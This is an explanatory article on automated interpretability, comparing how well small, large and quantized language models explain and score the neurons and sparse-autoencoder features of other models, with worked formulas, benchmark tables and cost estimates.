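# Can small or quantized models explain the internals of much larger models?

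## How one language model explains another

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts inside another respond to. It took its present form in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then test those descriptions (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-2 XL was already old and small, while GPT-4 was the strongest model OpenAI had released. Researchers have since run versions of the procedure on many other models, usually with an explaining model at least as large as the one it explains. Much less is known about using a small or compressed model to explain a very large one.

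### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Each token becomes a long list of numbers. A stack of layers changes this list, and the model uses the result to assign a probability to every possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly all its successors, each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes the result for each token separately. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers inside the MLP, and its value on a given token is its activation. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero.

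An explanation is based on a piece of text and a number for how strongly the neuron activates on each token. If the number is high on "plaintiff" and "appeal" and zero nearly everywhere else, "legal terms" is a reasonable guess at what the neuron responds to.

Often no such guess works. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire in several contexts that have nothing to do with each other. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and does so by giving each concept a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the autoencoder takes a list of activations x from one layer,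 re-expresses it as a second and usually longer list c, and rebuilds the original from that:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of c, so every active entry increases the loss, and most entries end up at zero. Each row of M is one direction, or feature, and the matching entry of c is that feature's activation. One feature Cunningham and colleagues found fires on apostrophes, but not on those in words like "we'll" and "won't", which other features cover.

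A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons to describe, and autoencoders can produce millions of features. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), has 458,752. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B that have about 131,000 features for each of 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in all. At a minute per feature, one person working full time would need more than forty years to describe them.

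Much of the appeal of small explainer models is their low cost. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with the commercial Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Explain, simulate, score

Three models have a part in the procedure of Bills and colleagues. The subject model is the one whose insides need explaining, the explainer writes the descriptions, and the simulator tests them. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, lay out the steps:

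1. Run a large body of text through the subject model and record every neuron's activation on every token. Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each.
2. For one neuron, take the five excerpts that contain its highest activations and give them to the explainer as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it. The explainer writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
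3. Give the simulator that description and some new excerpts, without their activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the simulation score.

In step 3, the simulator assigns a probability to each number on a scale from 0 to 10. Its prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, as *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes. A simulator that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8 therefore predicts 7.

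The correlation in step 4 is the ordinary Pearson coefficient. With a for the true activations, p for the predictions and bars for their averages,

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. Predictions unrelated to the truth score about 0, which is the chance level.

Suppose a neuron's true activations on a six-token text are (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 6). A simulator that predicts (0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 5) identifies the right tokens but gets the strengths slightly wrong. The numerator of r is 69.3 and the denominator is 70.3, so r is about 0.99. A simulator that predicts (0, 4, 8, 0, 4, 6) gets both nonzero activations exactly right, but the neuron is silent on two of the four tokens where it predicts activity. The numerator is then 48.7 and the denominator is 58.8, so r is still about 0.83.

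On the same text, a prediction of (0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 3) scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores overall scale. A prediction of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), which gives both tokens the same strength, scores about 0.99. Nearly all the credit here comes from picking the right tokens, and picking a few too many lowers the score surprisingly little.

That leniency can let an overly broad explanation score well. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator working from the explanation "the word stop" would predict activity on every "stop" in the text, much like the second prediction above, and its predictions could still correlate well with the feature's actual activity.

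A simulation score also depends on the choice of test texts. Most features are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activity to predict. Researchers therefore commonly mix random texts with ones that strongly activate the feature. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each, 640 tokens in all. Their scores fell considerably when they tested on random texts alone, as had those of Bills and colleagues.

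Real scores are mostly far below those in the toy example. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is no better than noise. For the neurons of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI reported just over 1,000 explanations that scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300, and said that the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Explanations written by a person do not score much higher, with a median simulation score of 0.36 in Paulo and colleagues' tests on autoencoder features.

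### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive, and Paulo and colleagues argue that it is also unnecessary. An autoencoder feature is zero on almost every token, so it is mostly described by where it fires, and an explanation should work as a classifier that separates active texts from inactive ones. The researchers test explanations this way with two simpler tasks. Any model that tests explanations is a scorer, and a simulator is one kind of scorer.

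In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and a handful of texts, and judges whether the feature fires somewhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones the feature fires on. For example, if the explanation is "the tight end position in American football", the scorer should accept marks around "tight end" in a sentence about Rob Gronkowski and reject marks around "defensive" in "defensive end".

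Studies usually report balanced accuracy for both tasks. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and their explanations, computes it for fuzzing as the average of the share of active cases that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive cases that it rejects. A scorer that always answers yes gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so it scores 0.5, which is also the average score for flipping a coin. Some studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC, and chance for detection is also 0.5 there.

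Paulo and colleagues checked these floors by scoring random explanations. They also counted the tokens a scorer must read to test one feature on 100 texts.

| Score | The scorer's answer | Chance level | Median with a random explanation | Input tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A number for every token | 0 | −0.02 | 104,900 to 496,900 |
| Detection | Yes or no for each text | 0.5 | 0.51 | 17,000 |
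| Fuzzing | Yes or no for each marked text | 0.5 | 0.51 | 19,600 |

Detection and simulation scores have different floors, so the same number can mean different things. A detection score of 0.75 is halfway between guessing and perfection, while a simulation score of 0.75 would put a GPT-2 XL neuron among the best explained in the model. The overprediction in the worked example, read as a yes or no for each token, marks both active tokens and two of the four silent ones as active. This gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.75, a less favorable result than its correlation of 0.83.

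The three scores for a single explanation can also differ widely. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in certain sentences. Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fit, but 0.43 on detection because linking verbs also appear in many sentences where the feature doesn't fire. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because marked links are easy to distinguish from marked non-links even when it is hard to work out which part of a link the feature fires on.

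Inactive texts drawn at random are often easy to reject, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder ones, on which a feature with a similar direction fires. Blind guessing scores 0.5, but a scorer can beat that without using the explanation if it picks up on how the test items were built. On stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features, Chen found that a rule that only counts the marked tokens, given the number of marks on the inactive items, scored 0.969 without reading any explanation. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

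### Two kinds of compression and three sizes

A compressed model can be one with fewer parameters, as Llama 3.1 8B has fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, or one that has been quantized, which means it keeps all its parameters but stores each in fewer bits. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a small set of values, 16 of them in the simplest 4-bit scheme. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes and the 70B model about 140. At 4 bits, the 70B model takes up about 35 gigabytes, still about twice the size of the unquantized 8B. Paulo and colleagues used a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B for most of their explaining and scoring, and the 8B model as a smaller alternative in their comparisons.

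The sizes of the subject, explainer and scorer can vary independently. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations and the weaker GPT-3.5 score them by simulation, because simulation needs token probabilities and OpenAI's public interface did not return them for GPT-4. When a small model both explains and scores, a low score could reflect a bad explanation or a bad test. Van der Ben and colleagues avoid this by using the same scorer for every explainer.

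The size ratio is the number of parameters in the subject model divided by the number in the explainer. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives about 1.75 trillion as the common guess for GPT-4, which would put the ratio below 0.001 in the original experiment, where GPT-4 explained GPT-2 XL. The ratio is about 0.13 when Llama 3.1 70B explains Gemma 2 9B, and it would be 50 if an 8-billion-parameter model explained a 400-billion-parameter one. Quantization doesn't change the ratio, because it reduces the number of bits used to store the parameters but not the number of parameters.

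Almost all published work is on explaining small models. Feldhus and Kopf's survey includes a table of which model explained which, and the largest language model explained there has 9 billion parameters. No explainer of known size in the table is smaller than the model it explains, though several are commercial models whose makers do not disclose their size.

But in the cases of practical interest, the model being explained is much larger than the explainer. OpenAI says it aims to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment. No larger model is available to explain the largest one, so the explainer can at best be about the same size, either the model itself or a peer. Because there are millions of features to explain, using a model that large is expensive, which favors a much smaller explainer.

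It is not obvious in advance whether explanations get worse when the subject is much larger than the explainer. The explainer only has to name what a few dozen snippets have in common, not reproduce what the subject does, and a feature that fires on apostrophes is as easy to spot in a huge model as in a tiny one. But Paulo and colleagues argue that explaining a feature by the texts that activate it means approximating the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard when the subject is highly capable and the task is difficult. They add that some features of such a model might still have simple effects on its output, which a weaker explainer could describe even if it could not explain what causes the features to activate.

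## How explanation quality changes with the size of the explainer

Larger explainers write better explanations, but the improvement is small compared with the difference in size. In the original 2023 experiments, Bills and colleagues found that the average simulation score rose with the explainer's capability, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. Atkinson and Feucht describe that rise as slow, while scores dropped sharply as the subject model grew.

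EleutherAI ran a similar comparison in July 2024 on GPT-2 autoencoders with about 132,000 features. Several models explained 350 features, and one researcher explained 35 by hand. Better models again wrote better explanations, and those from open models were somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

### From 8 billion to 70 billion parameters

Paulo and colleagues later made the comparison on just over 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. They tested each explanation on 100 texts that activate the feature (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that don't. The person's explanations and the simulation scores each cover only 100 features.

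The researchers also used an embedding score. A model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, and the score is the probability that an active text lies closer to the explanation than an inactive one. Chance is 0.5. The table gives the median for each explainer.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
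| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The 8B model has about a ninth as many parameters as the 70B model, but its explanations achieve most of the same improvement over random ones. On fuzzing, a random explanation scores 0.51. The 70B model's explanations score 0.25 higher and the 8B model's score 0.19 higher, which is 76% of the larger model's improvement. The same calculation gives 83% for detection, 81% for embedding and 90% for simulation.

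Fuzzing scores vary widely between features. The middle half of the 8B model's scores runs from 0.60 to 0.81, and the middle half of the 70B model's from 0.67 to 0.86. A feature's difficulty therefore matters much more than which of the two models explains it. The medians don't show whether the 8B model is slightly vaguer about every feature or matches the 70B model on most and badly misreads a few. Which is true matters a great deal to someone searching for one particular dangerous feature.

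In the published paper, the 8B model has identical fuzzing and detection results, including the ranges, in the table that compares explainers and in another that compares scorers, though these should be different experiments. In an earlier version, the 8B model scores 0.70 on both measures when it only explains and 0.67 when it also does the scoring. The 0.70 therefore seems to belong to the explainer comparison, and the scorer table probably repeats it by mistake. A researcher who used the 8B model for both jobs would have measured a fuzzing gap of 0.09 instead of 0.06, and would have wrongly attributed the extra 0.03 to the explanations.

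The 8B model in this comparison is also slightly smaller than its subject, which is about 1.1 times its size. So an explainer doesn't have to be larger than the model it explains, but this result is weak evidence about how well an explainer would work on a model 50 times its size.

Paulo and colleagues also had the 8B model explain features of Gemma 2 9B from their effects on its output. They amplified a feature inside Gemma and showed the explainer ten prompts, along with the next tokens whose probability rose the most. Given tokens such as "4", "10" and "40", the explainer might answer "numbers". Its explanations scored better than the same explanations shuffled among features, and they covered many features that had looked uninterpretable from the texts that activate them. The experiment didn't include a larger explainer, so it can't show how much worse the small model's explanations were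 than a larger model's would have been.

### Below 8 billion parameters

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested explainers as small as 1 billion parameters. They scored the descriptions on four measures, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Clarity tests whether a description is precise enough for the judge to write new texts that activate the feature. The researchers run those texts through the subject model and compare them with ordinary text. If P is the probability that a text written from the description activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary one,

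clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is 0 when the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely. One feature in the study activates on the idea of having something "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Most texts about belts don't activate the feature, so the description has low clarity even though it is nearly right.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing text. The judge rates how clearly each of 500 texts expresses the described concept. Fifty of the texts come from the feature's strongest activations and the rest from weaker ones. The score excludes doubtful cases and compares activations on texts that express the concept with activations on texts that don't.

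Purity measures whether the strongest activations belong to the concept alone. It ranks the same rated texts from strongest activation to weakest. At each text that fits the description, it takes the share of texts so far that fit, and then averages these shares. In symbols, with p for precision and r for recall at each threshold j,

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Suppose 10 of 500 texts fit a description. The feature activates most strongly on 10 unrelated texts, next on the 10 that fit, and least on everything else. Each fitting text outranks 480 of the other 490, so responsiveness is 0.96. Purity is only 0.33, because the 10 unrelated texts rank above all the fitting ones. A polysemantic neuron whose description covers only one of its meanings will often have high responsiveness and low purity like this.

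Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on what the subject model writes. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by factors between −50 and 50, let the subject continue 50 texts, and have the judge rate how often the concept appears. With R₀ for the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R* for the highest share at any setting,

faithfulness = max(R* − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

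They ran this test only where clarity and responsiveness both reached 0.5, which makes its averages harder to compare across explainers.

| Explainer | Purity | Clarity | Faithfulness | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
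| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Puri and colleagues do not name the subject model for this comparison. It may be Gemma 2 2B, because faithfulness near 0.17 matches their other results for autoencoder features from layer 20 of that model, while its neurons scored only about 0.01. If so, the 1B explainer was about half the size of the subject, and every other explainer of known size was larger than the subject.

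Explanation quality improves most when the explainer grows from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. Purity rises by 0.26 over that step, but by only 0.12 from the 3B model to GPT-4o. Clarity doesn't rise between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Llama 3.2 1B often failed to follow the prompt's output format, and Puri and colleagues blame this for its much poorer results on every measure. The prompt asks for a single line that begins with "Concept:", followed by a short phrase, or for "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the texts have no common theme. The model's scores therefore combine failures to find the pattern with failures to report it in usable form. The formatting failures are fairly easy to fix, since software can restrict a model's output to a fixed template. Without that restriction, it is hard to tell how much a 1B model understands of what it reads.

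A simple word-counting baseline beat the 1B explainer on all three measures. Puri and colleagues took 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and used TF-IDF, a standard formula that involves no language model, to list the words that are common in those texts but rare elsewhere. These lists scored 0.42 on clarity, 0.72 on responsiveness and 0.53 on purity. Their responsiveness score was within 0.01 of the 3B model's.

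A method that doesn't understand the texts can thus get a good part of the score. On clarity, GPT-4o scores 0.19 higher than the word lists and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.08 higher, or about 42% of GPT-4o's gain. On purity, the 8B model's gain is 65% of GPT-4o's. These figures are rough because they combine results from two tables, but they suggest that "76% of the 70B model's score" overstates how well the 8B model does. Random explanations are very easy to beat, so it is more useful to measure how much a small language model improves on the simplest alternative, the word lists.

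### A larger explainer or a better prompt

An explainer can also do better when given more information. Puri and colleagues separately varied the number of activating texts in the prompt and the number of worked examples of good answers. Increasing either number helped about as much as using a much larger model.

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 70B | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
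| Llama 70B to GPT-4o | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 5 activating texts to 50 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| No worked examples to 20 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

Using a longer prompt takes more computation, but far less than switching to a larger model. Adding 20 worked examples raised the average token count from 1,423 to 3,393, or about 2.4 times, while a 70B model takes roughly nine times as much computation per token as an 8B one. Commercial prices differ even more. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining a million features at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

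Puri and colleagues varied the prompt and the model in separate experiments, so they did not test whether an 8B model with a good prompt can replace a 70B model with a poor one. It may well be able to, but a small model might get less out of 50 texts than a large one does, particularly if it already struggles with the instructions.

Adding more examples also stops helping at some point. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, explanations based on more examples tended to score higher, but going from 40 to 60 examples changed the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.75 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.73.

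The choice of texts can matter more than their number. One feature of Gemma 2 9B fires most strongly on "buffer", but also fires on "buff", "buffet" and the name "Buffy". The explainer saw only the strongest examples at first and described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. This description scored 0.80 on fuzzing. The explainer added "buff" and "Buffy" when it was given examples from the whole range of activations, and the new description scored 0.95.

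For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse explanation. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote about prepositions and articles, and the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.54. The wider sample is better on average, but the choice of sample can change a single feature's score by more than 0.3, about five times the median gap between the 8B and 70B models.

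Paulo and colleagues found that asking their explainer, Llama 70B, to reason in writing before it answered brought no significant gain and took considerably more time and computation. EleutherAI had earlier found that models given this instruction overthink and focus on irrelevant details, which makes their explanations vague. Extra information about each feature also made little difference. The researchers suspected that this was due to the scale and quantization of their explainer, in which case larger models could benefit more from such additions.

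### Whether the gains level off

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as Llama 70B. They add that Claude might have scored higher with its own prompts, since they had first tuned theirs for Llama 3.1. Claude did come out ahead in EleutherAI's earlier comparison on GPT-2, which is another reason for caution about the conclusion.

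Alternatively, the explanations may have kept improving in ways the scores did not measure. Few randomly chosen texts contain the word "stop", so for the feature that fires on it only after "don't" or "won't", a stronger explainer that finds the full rule would score only slightly higher than a weaker one that answers "the word stop".

Results for narrower features fit this account. When Paulo and colleagues moved from autoencoders with 16,000 features to ones with 131,000, which split concepts more finely, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76. Puri and colleagues saw clarity fall from 0.57 to 0.46 between 16,000 and 65,000 features, and suggest that the explainer finds finer distinctions harder to put into words. The two studies used different subject models, so the comparison is loose. Still, examples of a narrow feature are easy to tell apart from random text, while the feature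 is hard to describe well enough to write new examples of it, and fuzzing tests only whether examples can be told apart.

EleutherAI ran into the same problem when it had a model write ten texts from each of about 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. The researchers could not tell whether the explanations lacked essential context or the model had written the texts poorly.

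If the scores have reached a ceiling, a more demanding measure such as clarity should still separate the stronger explainers, and it does. GPT-4o beats Llama 70B by 0.07 on clarity, more than the 70B model's lead over the 8B one, but by only 0.02 on responsiveness. Some of the clarity gap may come from the judge, GPT-4o mini, which wrote the test texts and may work better with descriptions from a closely related model. GPT-4o mini also outscored Llama 70B on clarity when it judged its own descriptions, although the two tied on responsiveness and purity.

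The person's explanations match Llama 70B's on fuzzing and detection but score higher on simulation, at 0.36 to 0.29. Simulation therefore left room for a better explainer to score higher, at least on those 100 features, yet Claude scored only 0.30. This looks like a real plateau between Llama 70B and Claude under these prompts, below the level a person can reach.

Some limits apply to explainers of every size. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainers excerpts of only 32 tokens, and they note that such short excerpts make complex features harder to identify. If a feature depends on something a page earlier, no explainer, however strong, can find that dependence in a 32-token excerpt.

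The evidence doesn't establish 70 billion parameters as a fixed point beyond which size stops mattering. The results above that size come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose sizes are undisclosed. All the explainers in both tables also date from 2024. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so a current 8B model could well do better than Llama 3.1 8B did, and frontier models have improved too.

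### Explainers that run experiments

All the explainers so far read a fixed set of texts and answer once, so they cannot check a guess. If every text in the prompt contains "can't", even a perfect reader cannot know whether "won't" would work as well.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer test its own hypotheses. The system starts from ten strongly activating texts and forms several hypotheses about the feature. For each one, it writes a test sentence, runs the sentence through the subject model and reads the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different test. The loop ends when the system has settled every hypothesis or used up its turns, and the explanation combines the surviving hypotheses. Bills and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler version. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise its explanations based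 on the results, which also raised scores.

For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the one-shot explanation was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both the agent and the one-shot baseline, so the difference comes from the procedure, not model size. The baseline followed Neuronpedia's standard method. They tested ten features in each of four layers of three subject models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature above half of its highest activation in the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score. The table averages both measures over the four layers.

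| Subject model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, agent | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

GPT-5 is far stronger than any explainer in the earlier comparisons, yet on average only about 30% of the sentences written from its one-shot explanations activated the feature. The same explanations had respectable simulation scores, around 0.64. Even a very capable explainer can evidently write explanations that are too vague when it sees only ten texts, and conventional scores will barely reflect this.

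The agent's gains should be discounted somewhat, because generative accuracy rewards writing sentences that activate the feature, which is what the agent practices. Its predictive accuracy rose by only 0.07 on average, and didn't rise in one layer of Qwen3-4B. With ten features per layer, a few lucky cases could also shift a result noticeably.

Han and colleagues did not try a small model as the agent. One might do well, because the activations come from the subject model. A weak explainer would therefore get the same reliable feedback as a strong one, and it could drop a bad guess without having to recognize it as bad beforehand. But the agent also has to design informative tests, keep several hypotheses apart and follow strict output formats for many turns, and Llama 3.2 1B could not reliably produce a single line in the right format. The main reason to want a small agent is to save compute.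 Each turn uses about 26,500 tokens, while a one-shot explanation from EleutherAI needed about 1,000 in total. One turn for each of the 5.5 million features in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders would take about 146 billion tokens.

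## How well small models predict activations from an explanation

Every score in the comparisons above also depends on the model that does the scoring. A scorer's job is easier than an explainer's in one respect, because it only has to apply a pattern it has been given. But simulation requires a predicted activation for every token, and the usual way of getting these predictions rules out many of the strongest models.

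### How a simulator produces a number

A simulator is an ordinary language model prompted to predict a neuron's activations from an explanation. The prompt contains a few examples of neurons with their explanations and activations, followed by the explanation being tested and a new text. The researchers rescale all activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and tell the model that most will be 0.

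At the place where a number belongs, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The procedure keeps the tokens "0" to "10" and ignores the rest. With pₖ for the probability of the number k, the predicted activation is

s = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 10·p₁₀) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p₁₀)

Suppose the model puts 0.60 on "0", 0.20 on "5", 0.10 on "8" and the remaining 0.10 on tokens that aren't numbers. The probability-weighted sum of the numbers is 1.8 and their total probability is 0.9, so the prediction is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2. Using only the most likely number would give 0 and ignore the 0.30 probability that the model put on the feature firing.

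The straightforward way to collect these predictions is to use a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the text up to that token, and the model gives its probabilities for the token's activation. A 64-token text takes 64 prompts, each repeating the instructions and worked examples.

Bills and colleagues found a way to get all the predictions in one pass through the model. A transformer computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input, not just at the end. The all-at-once prompt lists the whole text, one token per line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The software then looks up the probabilities the model assigned to numbers in the positions where "unknown" appears.

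This method requires the probabilities for positions inside the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models don't return, according to Paulo and colleagues. Choi and colleagues could not use most proprietary models as simulators for the same reason. Researchers therefore tend to use an open model that they can run themselves. It has to fit on their hardware, so it is often smaller than the model they would have preferred.

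A closed model can still simulate activations by copying the text into a structured format and writing a number beside each token. This method loses the weighted average, and a model can fail at it even if it understands the explanation. One common implementation assigns a prediction of 0 to every token in the text if the model miscopies it. Small models are more likely to make this kind of mistake.

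### What each method costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing one explanation on 100 texts. The dollar figures below are for 100,000 features at 2024 prices, which are now out of date, so the token counts are a better guide to how the methods compare today.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
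| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The all-at-once price for Claude is hypothetical because its interface did not return the necessary probabilities. Simulating with Claude therefore required the token-by-token method, which cost about 60 times as much as running Llama 70B all at once. For the 5.5 million features in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders, token-by-token simulation with Claude would have cost about $12 million, while detection with Llama 70B would have cost about $32,000.

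These estimates somewhat overstate the gap because Paulo and colleagues left out the savings from storing and reusing repeated input. A provider can reuse about 91% of the input in token-by-token simulation, compared with about 70% for detection.

Simulation is also slow. EleutherAI timed a quantized Llama 3 70B on a single graphics card and found that scoring five texts took 4.3 seconds by detection or fuzzing and 74 seconds by simulation. At those speeds, 1.5 million features would take about two and a half months by detection and three and a half years by simulation. Part of the difference came from the software that forced the simulator's output into a valid format.

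### What a larger simulator gains

Bills and colleagues varied the size of the simulator in their 2023 experiments. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, simulators improved steadily with size but still performed worse than humans.

Paulo and colleagues later gave the same explanations to three scorers. The table shows median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
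| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (doubtful) | 0.70 (doubtful) | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The two doubtful entries probably come from the explainer comparison by mistake. The 8B model's simulation score looks like a separate measurement. Its median is the same in both comparisons, but the middle half of the scores runs from 0.25 to 0.31 in the simulation comparison and from 0.23 to 0.30 in the explainer comparison.

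Claude and Llama 70B tie on fuzzing, and Claude is slightly behind on detection. On simulation, Claude leads by 0.04, more than the 70B model's lead over the 8B model. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to simulation being a more complex task. Some of the lead could also come from how simulation was run, because the Llama models could do it all at once and Claude could not. The simulation scores also cover only about 100 features.

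Another experiment, in EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations*, found almost no benefit from using a larger model. Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B texts of 32 tokens and asked whether a given feature of Gemma 2 9B was active on the last token. For each text, they asked about every active feature and 1,000 inactive ones. The 8B model recognized 42% of the active features, with an AUC of 0.82, and Llama 70B recognized 44%, with an AUC of 0.84.

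The researchers then asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how strongly a feature fires, using only features that were active. The correlation between its ratings and the true strengths was at most about 0.2. A one-sentence explanation may not contain enough information for finer judgments of strength, or for much else that a larger model might add.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) studies a related task, predicting another model's outputs instead of its activations. It compares each simulator's predictions with and without an explanation. With Qwen-3.5-9B, explanations based on concepts or on influential parts of the input improved predictions by a small but significant amount. Three of the four simulators retained in the comparison showed similar gains. The fourth did not, and it also agreed less with the model it was predicting, so limited capability may partly explain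 the result.

The comparison without an explanation is important because a strong simulator might guess well from the text alone. This seems to be a smaller problem for activations, since simulation scores fall to about 0 with a random explanation.

### Why yes-or-no questions suit small models

For 100 texts of 32 tokens, a simulator has to make 3,200 numerical predictions, while a detection scorer makes only 100 judgments. The detection scorer reads five texts at a time and returns a one or zero for each, without having to identify which token the feature fires on. EleutherAI describes detection as closer to what language models ordinarily do and less dependent on worked examples, and argues that smaller and faster models can therefore give reliable scores.

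Fuzzing also removes the need to locate the feature, because the tokens are already marked. This simplifies the answer but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When the EleutherAI researchers inspected individual features, they found that their scorer, Llama 3 70B, did well on correctly marked texts but "utterly fails" on wrongly marked ones. The wrong marks were on random tokens in texts where the feature does fire, so the subject fit the explanation and only the position was wrong. The researchers suspected the task was too hard for the model.

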